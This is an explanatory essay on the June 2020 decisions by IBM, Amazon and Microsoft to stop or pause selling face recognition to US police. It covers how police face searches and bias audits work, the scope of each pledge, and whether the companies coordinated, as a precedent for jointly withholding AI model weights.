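# The June 2020 refusals by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to sell face recognition to police, and what they suggest for jointly withholding AI model weights

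## How police use face recognition, and the pressure on its sellers before June 2020

Face recognition is software that judges whether two photographs show the same person. American police use it mostly to put a name to a face: a detective has a picture of an unknown suspect and wants to know who it is. Between 8 and 11 June 2020 three large technology companies, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, each announced that it would withhold the technology from US police or leave the business altogether. Smaller firms that lived off such sales carried on. Big AI companies have rarely turned away the same customer in the same week, so the episode is an obvious comparison for a newer proposal, that AI developers jointly refuse to release the weights of dangerous models. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run and alter it.)

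The refusals came after two years of public argument about how well the software worked, and on whom. In much of that argument, people treated programs that do quite different jobs as if they were the same.

### A police search, step by step

A search starts with a probe photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face in it, and a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is not built to recognise any particular person, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its developer trained it on labelled pictures of other people, and it has usually never processed the suspect's face before.

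The software then compares the probe's template with the templates of a gallery, the labelled faces that the police have stored, such as a county's booking photographs. Each comparison gives a similarity score on a scale that the vendor chooses. Amazon presented its score as a percentage of "confidence", which is easy to misread, because a score of 99% does not mean that the match is right 99 times in 100.

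The operator then picks a minimum score, called the threshold, and the system drops every pair that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, in which the system returns the wrong person, but increases false negatives, in which the right person is in the gallery but the system doesn't return them.

The officer receives a ranked list of candidates to check by eye. In one common set-up, which Grother and colleagues call "investigation", the system has in effect no score threshold and returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, however poor their scores. If the suspect is not in the gallery, everybody on the list is the wrong person, and only the human reviewer can keep a detective from pursuing one of them. People vary a good deal in how well they compare faces, and some are bad at it.

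Sheriff's deputies in Washington County, Oregon, had a mobile app, built on Amazon's Rekognition service, that searched a database of 300,000 faces, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. The app showed the five best matches, however low their scores, according to *About-Face* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Officers ran more than a thousand searches in a year, mostly over minor crimes, and Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* adds that they also tried the app on an artist's sketch.

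All of this is face identification, which compares one image against many. One-to-one verification is simpler. It checks a face against a single stored picture of the person someone claims to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. A false positive in verification lets an impostor in, while one in a police search can bring an innocent person under suspicion. Face analysis uses different technology to estimate a trait such as gender or age from one image, without comparing people. Police had some interest in that too. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020) that IBM had used New York surveillance footage to build a system for searching people by skin tone.

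### What the tests measured

The best-known evidence of bias concerns face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under its Face++ brand) sold to software developers. In April and May 2017, they ran official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament through the three services. The portraits came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for a wide range of skin types and a fair balance of men and women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the lower three points as lighter and the upper three as darker.

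All three did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying between a fifth and a third of them, and made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The portraits from some African parliaments were of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether this explained the gap by looking separately at South Africa, where the images were good and both skin groups were well represented. The pattern held there, and Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

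Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018, adding Amazon and a small firm, Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The three original companies had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and these did much better. Amazon performed much as its rivals had a year earlier.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
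| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | – | – | 31.4 points |

Amazon objected at once. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, made two main complaints. The researchers had used an outdated version of the service, and they had tested face analysis while the public worry was about identification, which is a separate feature. Amazon's own run of 12,000 images on the newer version had found no significant difference in gender classification between ethnic groups. When it searched parliamentary portraits against a million other faces, at a threshold of 99%, it got no false positives. (The post gives no figure for the true matches that so strict a setting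 would miss.)

Amazon's second complaint, which Grother and colleagues also make, was fair. The gender studies did not test face recognition, although people widely cited them as if they had. Critics replied that gender classification and face recognition are not as separate as Amazon claimed. Whittaker noted that vendors often sell them as a package and train both on the same collections of photographs, so a skewed collection can affect either one. That is a reason to suspect face recognition of similar flaws, but identification would have to be measured to find out whether it has them.

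*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit on a different set of faces, found that the gender-classification gap had shrunk to 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Large gaps remained on other tasks, so the companies seem to have fixed mainly what outsiders had publicly measured.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did test identification. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018), Jacob Snow, a lawyer at its Northern California branch, describes how the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for every sitting member of Congress, using Amazon's default match settings. The test cost $12.33. The software matched 28 members to someone else's arrest photograph. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, where a proportional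 share would be five or six. The gap suggests that the software makes more errors on people of color, though the count is small.

The test compared 535 politicians with 25,000 photographs, about 13.4 million comparisons in all, so its 28 errors amount to roughly one in 480,000. That is an excellent record per comparison, but it still means one false match in every 19 searches. At the same error rate per comparison, nearly half of all searches of a gallery of 300,000, the size of Washington County's, would turn up at least one wrong person. This assumes that errors fall evenly, which they do not, but false matches do become more likely as a gallery grows, because it contains more lookalikes.

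Amazon defended itself by pointing to the confidence threshold, which was 80% by default. A spokesperson said that setting was fine for pictures of hot dogs and chairs but wrong for police work, for which the company advised "at least 95%", according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later, Wood's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) gave the figure for police as 99%. Amazon also reran the test at the stricter setting against a larger set of faces and reported no false matches.

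The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon's stated threshold had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. It also found a June 2017 blog post in which Amazon and Washington County jointly showed other users how to search arrest photographs with the threshold set at 85%. More damagingly, the news site Gizmodo reported in early 2019 that the county used no threshold at all. According to POGO, Amazon then defended the practice by saying that humans reviewed every lead, before going back to recommending 99%.

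The ACLU had tested the software at its default setting of 80%. Amazon was right that this was a bad choice for police work, but it had shipped the software with that default and did not make police change it. Amazon had responded with a test at a different setting, which its own showcase customer did not use. Neither test included the officer who looks at the five faces and decides.

A much larger study by Grother and colleagues at NIST, published in December 2019, tested face recognition itself. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from US government files. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West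 Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms from China produced few false positives on East Asian faces. On American mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had higher false positive rates than men, but sex made less difference than race.

Most of those comparisons were one-to-one. NIST also tested one-to-many searches, the kind that police run, on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. It found more false positives for African American women, but not with every algorithm. Some very accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A police force could therefore buy a system with a serious racial skew or one with hardly any, and it needed to know which. Rekognition's buyers could not look this up, because NIST tested software outside the seller's cloud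 and Amazon had said that Rekognition could not be downloaded for such testing.

All these figures are now out of date. NIST has kept testing, and the leading algorithms of 2025 and 2026 make far fewer errors on good photographs than those of 2019 did.

Even then, better accuracy would not have satisfied every critic. Whittaker argued that police could still use a system that worked equally well on everyone to watch people without their knowledge, and that they would use it mainly in Black and immigrant neighbourhoods. A company that withdraws because its product makes mistakes can return once it has fixed them, but greater accuracy makes surveillance worse, so a company that withdraws over surveillance has to wait for legal limits or stay out.

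### The campaign against the sellers

Amazon became the main target because of emails that the ACLU of Northern California released in May 2018, after six months of public-records requests. The emails showed Amazon staff helping police in Washington County and in Orlando, Florida, set up Rekognition. Orlando's use was more alarming because it ran on footage from the city's surveillance cameras. Amazon advertised that the service could pick out up to 100 people in one image and follow them through live video.

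On 18 June 2018, campaigners took a petition with over 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations to Amazon's headquarters. The same day, 19 investor groups wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, warning of the risk to the share price. Three days later, Amazon employees sent Bezos their own letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Orlando let its contract lapse that month. The city left open the possibility of another test, and was running a pilot again by 2019. In the spring of that year, more than 70 AI researchers signed an open letter calling on Amazon to end police sales. In May, shareholders rejected two proposals, one to restrict the sales and one to study them.

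Amazon did not change its position. *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures* (Wen and Holweg, 2023) compared how four companies handled criticism of their face recognition and described Amazon's approach as deflection, saying it blamed customers, the police and the researchers. IBM mostly tried to improve its software and data, while Microsoft called for regulation and brought in outside auditors. The paper also looked for a financial penalty and found short-lived dips in share returns and in the tone of press coverage, but no significant lasting effect. It covered only the four weeks before and after the first critical report, so it could not have detected a slow loss of business. Still, its results give no sign that investors were forcing any of the companies to act.

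In December 2018, Google said that its cloud division would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. In June 2019, Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice and ruled out face matching on its cameras for the time being. Both refusals were provisional, and neither company was giving up existing sales of face recognition to police. Amazon did not follow them, and went on offering Rekognition to police for about eighteen months after Google's announcement.

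It was still doing so on 25 May 2020, when a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man. Protests against police racism then spread across the country.

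## What each company withheld, and what it cost them

Two weeks after Floyd's death, three of the sellers changed their policies. On Monday 8 June 2020 Arvind Krishna, IBM's new chief executive, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress about racial justice and mentioned, partway through, that IBM no longer offered face recognition. Amazon posted a two-paragraph notice on Wednesday. On Thursday Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, announced his company's promise in a live interview with a Washington Post columnist. The three companies had promised quite different things, though news reports often treated the promises as the same.

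| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product covered | "General purpose" face recognition and face analysis software | "Facial recognition technology", which Amazon sells as part of Rekognition | "Facial recognition technology" |
| Buyers covered | All | "Police", with no definition | "Police departments in the United States" |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Open-ended |
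| Condition for ending | None | None; the year simply runs out | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
| Exceptions | None stated, but anything not "general purpose" falls outside | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | None stated |
| Means of checking | None | None | None for outsiders; unspecified "review factors" inside the company |

### The wording

Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints Krishna's letter in full. Most of it is about other things, such as a federal registry of police misconduct and grants for job training. On face recognition, Krishna wrote that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". As worded, this is the broadest of the three pledges. It covers face analysis as well as identification, applies to shops and airports as much as to police forces, and has no expiry date.

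IBM never defined "general purpose". The phrase could mean off-the-shelf software that a customer can put to any use, which would leave IBM free to build a custom system for a single police force. Privacy International's *IBM (not) ending facial recognition* raised this possibility straight away. On 25 June, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, sent IBM fifteen questions, including what "general purpose" meant, which contracts would end, and whether any of this applied outside the United States. According to EDRi's *IBM’s facial recognition*, IBM's chief privacy officer sent back one page on 8 July that answered none of them.

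IBM gave reporters a little more detail. The Express Tribune's *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020), a Reuters story, added that IBM had stopped developing and researching the technology, which goes further than the letter. But ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reported, citing the news site Axios, that IBM would keep supporting clients who already had the software. Both reports can be true, in which case "no longer offers" meant that IBM would make no new sales but existing customers would keep what they had. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* described IBM as "mostly exiting" the business, which seems about right.

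Krishna told Congress that he opposed the use of face recognition for certain purposes, including mass surveillance and racial profiling, no matter who made the software. On ordinary police use, he asked only for a national dialogue about "whether and how" police should use the technology.

Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, for one year. *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two short paragraphs long. In one respect the pledge was stricter than the others. Because it suspended use, it applied to existing customers as well as new ones, while Microsoft promised only not to sell.

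Amazon's notice is otherwise vague and does not define "police". City forces clearly count, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, acted as though it did too, but it is less clear whether border agents, prison staff and the FBI do. Pisani and O'Brien (2020), in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*, wrote for the Associated Press that it was unclear whether the ban covered federal agencies, and that Amazon did not respond to questions.

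The exceptions are open-ended as well. Amazon said it would keep serving "organizations like" Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics, which use the software to look for trafficking victims and missing children. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, objected that this let some law enforcement searches continue. It called the pause partial and "too little, too late" (S.T.O.P., 2020).

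The notice also names Rekognition in its title but refers only to "facial recognition technology" in its text. Rekognition has several features, and Amazon had answered its critics by insisting that face analysis and face identification were separate. If Amazon still held to that distinction, police could presumably have kept using the software to guess a stranger's gender or mood. Nobody seems to have pressed the company on this, and few police forces would have had much interest in face analysis anyway.

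The weakest part of Amazon's pledge was that it would expire in June 2021 whether or not Congress had passed rules. Amazon hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time" to pass them, but if Congress did not, the company would have to make a new decision to extend the pause.

Microsoft's pledge, by contrast, would last indefinitely if Congress did nothing. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) quotes at length from an interview in which Smith said that Microsoft would not sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights".

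Still, Smith left it to Microsoft to decide whether a given law was grounded in human rights. The company was also trying to shape the law. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, responded to the announcement by asking Microsoft to stop promoting legislation that, in his view, would "legitimize and expand" police use of face recognition. A permissive federal law might have satisfied Microsoft's condition but dismayed the people who had campaigned for the pledge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the announcement a good step, according to Bekker, but wanted the sales to end permanently.

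"Police departments in the United States" excludes foreign police and federal agencies, and on a strict reading it might exclude county sheriffs. Smith promised extra "review factors" for other uses of the technology but did not say what they were. VentureBeat's *Microsoft won't sell police facial recognition until there's a national law* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson, when asked, confirmed his remarks and added nothing.

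The biggest gap in the promises was federal agencies. A week after Smith's interview, neither Microsoft nor Amazon had confirmed that its promise covered the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*. IBM's withdrawal did cover them, at least for "general purpose" software, because it applied to the product rather than to a type of buyer. It should have covered foreign police for the same reason, though IBM would not confirm this to EDRi. Amazon's notice doesn't mention any country, so it was unclear whether it applied to police abroad.

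Amazon and Microsoft both ran face recognition as a cloud service, which other firms could build into their own products and resell. Amazon's ban on police use would in principle cover an officer who reached Rekognition through another firm's app, but Microsoft's promise not to sell to police departments might not cover the same kind of use, since its customer would be the firm that made the app. Neither company explained how it would find out if police were using its service this way.

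None of the three companies offered an audit or a list of customers. BuzzFeed News asked each of them which police departments had used its face recognition, and all three refused to say. This made the pledges hard for outsiders to check, and any estimate of what the pledges cost the companies has to come from public records and news reporting.

### What they had been selling

IBM's announcement looks less bold in light of the dates of its work with police, though Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it at the time the boldest move yet by a big technology firm. The IBM product most plainly meant for police was Intelligent Video Analytics, which searched surveillance camera feeds for faces and objects. IBM had sold it in 2012 to Davao City in the Philippines, where Human Rights Watch had already found signs that the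 police were complicit in death squads. IBM had also developed video search software with the New York police, including the search by skin tone that Whittaker described to Congress. A police spokesman said that officers had orders not to use that feature and that the city had phased the software out of its main surveillance system in 2016.

IBM took Intelligent Video Analytics off the market more than a year before Krishna's letter. According to Type Investigations' *IBM Withdraws Video Analytics Surveillance Product Following Media Scrutiny* (2019), IBM posted a little-noticed announcement on its website on 23 April 2019 that it was withdrawing the product from marketing and would not replace it. The trade publication IPVM first reported the withdrawal in May, after IBM did not appear at a large security exhibition where it had planned to promote the software. Type Investigations published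 its report in July, after asking IBM for comment for several weeks and getting none. Sources may therefore date the withdrawal to April, May or July 2019, depending on whether they use IBM's notice or the reporting.

IBM closed a different product, Watson Visual Recognition, to new users on 7 January 2021 and ended it on 1 December 2021, according to *VisualRecognition*, its reference page for programmers. The page describes a tool for detecting objects in images, so these dates are poor evidence of when IBM stopped offering face recognition.

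In his letter, Krishna wrote only that IBM "no longer offers" face recognition, without naming products or dates. IPVM attributed the 2019 withdrawal partly to bad press and partly to "poor market performance". At least part of what Krishna announced in June 2020 had therefore already happened, for commercial as well as ethical reasons.

Amazon was still actively selling, but it had very few known police customers. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who had collected public records on police face recognition, found only two American agencies that had used or tested Rekognition. They were Orlando, which had since dropped it, and Washington County. Garvie told Pisani and O'Brien that the moratorium was an important symbolic step but would not change much, because Amazon was not a major supplier.

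Washington County paid Amazon very little. Biometric Update cited two reported prices, one of $400 for setup and about $6 a month, and another of $700 for setup and about $7 a month. The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, most of them much smaller than Washington County's. If every agency had paid the higher monthly fee, about $84 a year, Amazon would have earned about $1.5 million a year in monthly fees, a negligible amount for a company of its size.

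That sum leaves out a good deal. Amazon charged partly by the number of faces stored, so a state with millions of photographs would have paid more than a county with 300,000, and live video might have been a bigger business than searches of still pictures. Garvie's count is also a minimum, because a records search finds only what agencies disclose and a charge of $7 a month is easy to overlook in a county's accounts. *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a 2019 Washington Post report reprinted by the Daily Herald, mentions that FBI agents said they had also tested Rekognition, and that Amazon had pitched it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

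Amazon mainly gave up a chance to grow. Its staff had treated Washington County, a customer worth $84 a year, as a way into a much larger market. Chris Adzima, the programmer who set up the county's system, had it running in under three weeks, and an Amazon account executive told him by email that he was now "AWS-famous" (AWS is Amazon's cloud division). The same executive wanted to introduce him to a manager at a body-camera company who was curious how the county had overcome resistance. ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* adds that Amazon offered to put the county in touch with other government customers, and had the county sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for a look at Amazon's plans for the product.

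After Amazon gave notice of its moratorium, Washington County suspended its use of face recognition indefinitely. More than 150 of its officers had used the system, and sheriff's officials credited it with dozens of arrests. Amazon's pledge was guaranteed for the shortest time of the three, but it was the only one that visibly took a working search tool away from American police.

Smith said Microsoft was not selling face recognition to any US police department when it made its pledge, so it had no such sales to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He attributed this to principles the company had adopted earlier, and there is some evidence for that. In April 2019 he had described turning down a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. The agency wanted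 the technology in its cars and body cameras, according to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had also refused an unnamed foreign city that wanted it for cameras in public places.

In the same period, though, Microsoft approved a deal to put the technology in an American prison. So before June 2020 it had judged police and prison customers case by case, and the pledge replaced that with a flat refusal for police customers only. Microsoft lost no current revenue, but it could no longer accept a more modest request from a police department than the one from California.

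### The pitch to the Drug Enforcement Administration

Microsoft had looked for law enforcement customers elsewhere. On 17 June, six days after Smith's interview, the ACLU released emails between Microsoft and the DEA that the ACLU had obtained by suing the government.

The emails, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2020) put online, begin in September 2017. The DEA's chief technology officer told colleagues that a team was coming from Microsoft's headquarters to discuss uses for Microsoft's translation, transcription and face recognition services. Only some of these ran on Microsoft's government cloud, and the company wanted to know which others to move there. On 1 November DEA staff attended a half-day workshop at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. That afternoon a Microsoft employee emailed them a list of what they had seen, including a face service that could "Identify similar faces,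 develop a face database", and asked how to take the next step towards a prototype.

The DEA's part in the exchange was less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Face recognition was one item on a long agenda. Two days later, an agent wrote back and singled out a tool for *blurring* faces in video, which a colleague had liked. But BuzzFeed News found that a Microsoft employee asked for another meeting in November 2018, four months after Smith publicly called on the government to regulate face recognition.

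The ACLU said that the DEA piloted the technology, but BuzzFeed News could not tell from the emails whether anyone built a prototype. In the ACLU's reading, the DEA had not bought the product by November 2018, partly because it worried about the criticism the FBI was getting for its own searches.

It is unclear whether Microsoft won a DEA contract after that. The emails show that it had been pursuing a federal police agency as a customer, and Smith's wording in June 2020 left it free to continue. Federal demand was substantial, with the FBI alone running more than 52,000 face recognition searches in one year, compared with a little over a thousand in Washington County. When BuzzFeed News asked whether Microsoft supplied any federal law enforcement agency, the company did not immediately comment.

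### The charge of public relations

Critics were quick to call the refusals public relations. *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever*, a 2020 column in The Nation Thailand, compared the companies to dominoes in a row of publicity stunts and noted that none was a big supplier to police. Privacy International called IBM's letter a "PR stunt" by a company that had sold police many other technologies, including a system that classified high-risk offenders for Atlanta police. The letter helps their argument. A few lines after withdrawing face recognition, Krishna urged Congress to encourage police to use body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques", and IBM sold data analytics.

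Much of the charge is true. IBM gave up a product that had sold badly, Microsoft had no police customers to lose, and Amazon had one known police account, worth a few dollars a month. All three acted during the largest protests in years, then declined to answer simple questions about what they had done. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its pledge could at least have published a list of the police customers it was cutting off.

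The charge fits IBM least well, because Krishna asked for things that were bound to annoy some police customers. He wanted Congress to cut back qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields officers from many lawsuits. Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, later urged Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act. Bernoff expected IBM's stand to lose it some business and win it friends in government, and thought the company hoped to "do well by doing good". In September 2020 IBM asked the Commerce Department to limit exports of one-to-many face recognition to repressive governments, according to a Reuters story in Egypt Independent. That request is weaker evidence of sincerity, since IBM had already left the business and the limits would have affected other firms.

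The best reply to the critics grants that the companies were protecting their reputations, but holds that neither the motive nor the lost revenue matters much because the pledges were valuable mainly for their effect on lawmakers. Campaigners had spent two years trying to make police sales embarrassing, and in June 2020 the sales became embarrassing enough for Amazon to stop. In a statement from the ACLU (2020), Nicole Ozer of its Northern California branch noted that Amazon had taken two years to get there, but she welcomed the result. Cagle argued that once even the makers refuse to sell a technology because it is so dangerous, legislators can no longer deny the threat.

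Cagle credits the companies with admitting the danger, but they mostly avoided doing so, and a legislator who wanted to dismiss it could have quoted any of them. Amazon gave no reason for acting when it did and conceded no fault in Rekognition. Smith talked about listening and learning. Krishna came closest to an admission, but he still called artificial intelligence a powerful tool that could help police keep people safe.

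A pledge that rests on reputation also lasts only as long as the public pays attention. Joy Buolamwini, whose audits had done much to start the argument, told Consumer Reports that "we cannot rely on self-regulation" and called for a federal moratorium on all government use. Smith agreed that Congress had to act, but he wanted it to regulate the technology rather than halt its use. He warned in the same interview that if all the "responsible" companies abandoned the police market to firms with fewer scruples, Black Americans would not be well served. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, repeated the warning five days later. The warning was convenient for Microsoft, since the law it wanted would also have let it sell to police again, but police could already buy from the kind of firms it described.

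## Whether the three companies acted together

From outside, the three announcements looked coordinated. Fortune (2020) reported that Microsoft had followed Amazon, which had followed IBM, "in rapid succession", and rival companies do not often drop the same customer within four days. If the companies agreed to act together, the episode is a real precedent for AI developers considering a joint refusal. It is a much weaker one if each company decided for itself, because none of them had to make or keep a promise to a rival.

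Lawyers call similar actions by several companies parallel conduct, whether or not the companies agreed on them. The June pledges were parallel conduct, and they could have come about in at least four ways.

### Four explanations

The simplest way the companies could have acted together is by explicit agreement, with each promising the others to stop selling to police. This would normally leave traces, such as calls or emails before 8 June. The pledges should also have some term in common, since the companies would have had to agree on something.

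Companies can reach a tacit understanding without talking to each other. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices high for years because each knows that the other would match a cut. Similarly, each technology company might have held back from police sales because it counted on the others to do the same. If so, one would expect public hints beforehand that a company would stop if its rivals did. One would also expect the pledges to be similar enough for each company to see whether the others were keeping them, and each company to be ready to resume sales if a rival did.

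In a cascade, one company refuses for its own reasons, and its refusal puts more pressure on the companies still selling. Critics have fewer targets left and can point to a competitor that has already stopped. The later companies don't have to trust anyone, because they are reacting to a refusal that has already happened. The refusals in a cascade should come in a clear order with short gaps, and campaigners should use each one to press the next company. The terms would probably differ, since each company would be writing its own in a hurry. Antitrust lawyers call it conscious parallelism when companies watch and react to one another without agreeing to anything.

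Finally, the three companies may have responded separately to the protests. In that case, each would have acted even if the others had done nothing, and the order in which they acted would be a coincidence. We would also expect companies that sold no face recognition to have made similar gestures at the time.

### The record, day by day

| Date (2020) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Monday 25 May | A Minneapolis police officer kills George Floyd |
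| Wednesday 27 May | Proposals on Rekognition fail at Amazon's shareholder meeting |
| First week of June | A California face recognition bill that Microsoft supports fails |
| Monday 8 June | Democrats introduce the Justice in Policing Act in Congress; IBM sends its letter |
| Tuesday 9 June | Floyd's funeral; more than 250 Microsoft employees urge the company to end its police contracts |
| Wednesday 10 June | Amazon announces its one-year pause; campaigners turn to Microsoft |
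| Thursday 11 June | Brad Smith announces Microsoft's pledge |
| Friday 12 June | A former intelligence chief calls for Microsoft to lose its federal contracts |

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft seemed ready to make concessions in the days after George Floyd's killing. At Amazon's annual meeting, shareholders rejected several proposals about Rekognition and the company's other surveillance products, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon could have continued as before, but exactly two weeks later it announced the pause. Isedua Oribhabor of the digital-rights group Access Now credited years of pressure from investors and campaigners. That pressure surely helped, but Amazon had resisted it for two years, so something else must explain the timing.

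Amazon's support for the protests is one possible reason for its refusal. The company had put a "Black Lives Matter" banner on its home page, and when a customer complained, Jeff Bezos publicly replied that he was happy to lose such a customer. Wen and Holweg recount that critics called this hypocritical because Amazon sold face recognition to the police.

Microsoft was still lobbying in California for a bill that would have let police use face recognition with some restrictions. About 65 civil rights organisations opposed it, according to The Nation Thailand. A day after the dispute over the bill, Satya Nadella told employees that Microsoft would support racial justice. Microsoft would have had less reason to spend that week on the bill if it had already agreed with its rivals to leave the police market. However, supporting the bill did not strictly contradict its later pledge on police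 sales, since Microsoft wanted a law in place before it sold to police.

IBM sent its letter to Congress on the day Democrats introduced their police reform bill, and the letter supported the bill. *IBM Ditches Facial Recognition* (Crooks and Liars, 2020) reports that a person familiar with IBM's decision told CNBC it came as Floyd's death pushed police reform into the national conversation. IBM appears to have timed its announcement to coincide with the bill, and nothing in the announcement required a rival to do the same.

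The ACLU welcomed IBM's decision and urged the company's competitors to follow. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Joy Buolamwini founded, published a statement titled *IBM Leads, More Should Follow*. On Tuesday Buolamwini told VentureBeat that Google and IBM had stepped back and that Microsoft's workers were already mobilising. VentureBeat's article, published on Wednesday, described Amazon and Microsoft as the only two major technology companies still trying to sell face recognition to governments and police. Amazon announced its pause a few hours later.

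Microsoft was then the only one of the three that had not announced a refusal. The ACLU urged it "to join IBM, Google, and Amazon", according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police while advocates push Microsoft*. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) wrote that Microsoft "must now follow suit" and described it as one of the largest sellers of face surveillance to police, a description EFF later had to correct. The mistake suggests that Microsoft came under pressure because it was famous and the last of the three to act, regardless of what it actually sold.

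The Microsoft employees' letter came a day after IBM's announcement, but the employees may have been reacting to the protests and not to IBM. VentureBeat described the letter as a demand to end police contracts in general, while Biometric Update reported that it was about face recognition contracts, which Smith said Microsoft did not have.

### Testing the explanations

No evidence has come to light that the companies discussed their announcements with each other. Microsoft (2018) wrote of working with other companies through groups such as the Partnership on AI, to which Amazon and IBM also belonged. But large companies in the same industry always have opportunities to talk, so their shared membership gives very little reason to think they discussed the announcements.

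The terms of the three promises are better evidence. They differ so much that it is hard to say what the companies could have agreed on. The companies might have varied the terms to disguise a deal, but the public was urging them to refuse, so the main reason to hide one would have been antitrust law.

A tacit understanding is a little more plausible, because Smith had at least invited others to act. In the speech recorded in Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018), he said that Microsoft was committed to working "across our industry" on principles for the technology. That is far from a hint that Microsoft would stop selling if Amazon did, and none of the June pledges depended on what a rival did. Smith's warning about responsible companies abandoning the police market would also be odd if he had been counting on the others to leave it.

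The companies had also behaved very differently until then. Wen and Holweg compared Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google using 166 media reports and 48 company documents, including deleted statements recovered from an internet archive. They rated Amazon the most defensive, followed by IBM and Microsoft, and Google the most accommodating because it had held back before the worst of the criticism.

The companies differed in substance as well as tone. In late 2018, when Microsoft was asking for regulation, Amazon thought it was too early for broad rules. In January 2020, when the European Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on face recognition in public places, Google's chief executive welcomed the idea and Smith objected to it. IBM had tried to fix the bias in its software by publishing a more varied set of a million faces, but this caused a new scandal because it had taken the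 photographs from Flickr without asking the site's users. In September 2019, IBM quietly removed a face detection tool from the services it offered to programmers. It had therefore begun to retreat nine months before Krishna wrote his letter, and a deal made in June 2020 cannot explain that earlier step.

Wen and Holweg worked from public material, so their study could not have detected a private phone call between the companies. They describe Microsoft as "following its competitors", which establishes the order of events but not the reason for them. The comparison does make a long-standing understanding between the companies unlikely, because they had spent two years disagreeing in public about what to do.

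The two remaining explanations, a cascade and a shared cause, are harder to separate. The protests clearly mattered, and companies in other businesses were making similar gestures. Foursquare, a location-data company, decided not to provide analytics on data from the protests, according to VentureBeat. But the protests had gone on for about two weeks before IBM, Amazon or Microsoft acted, and then all three acted within four days.

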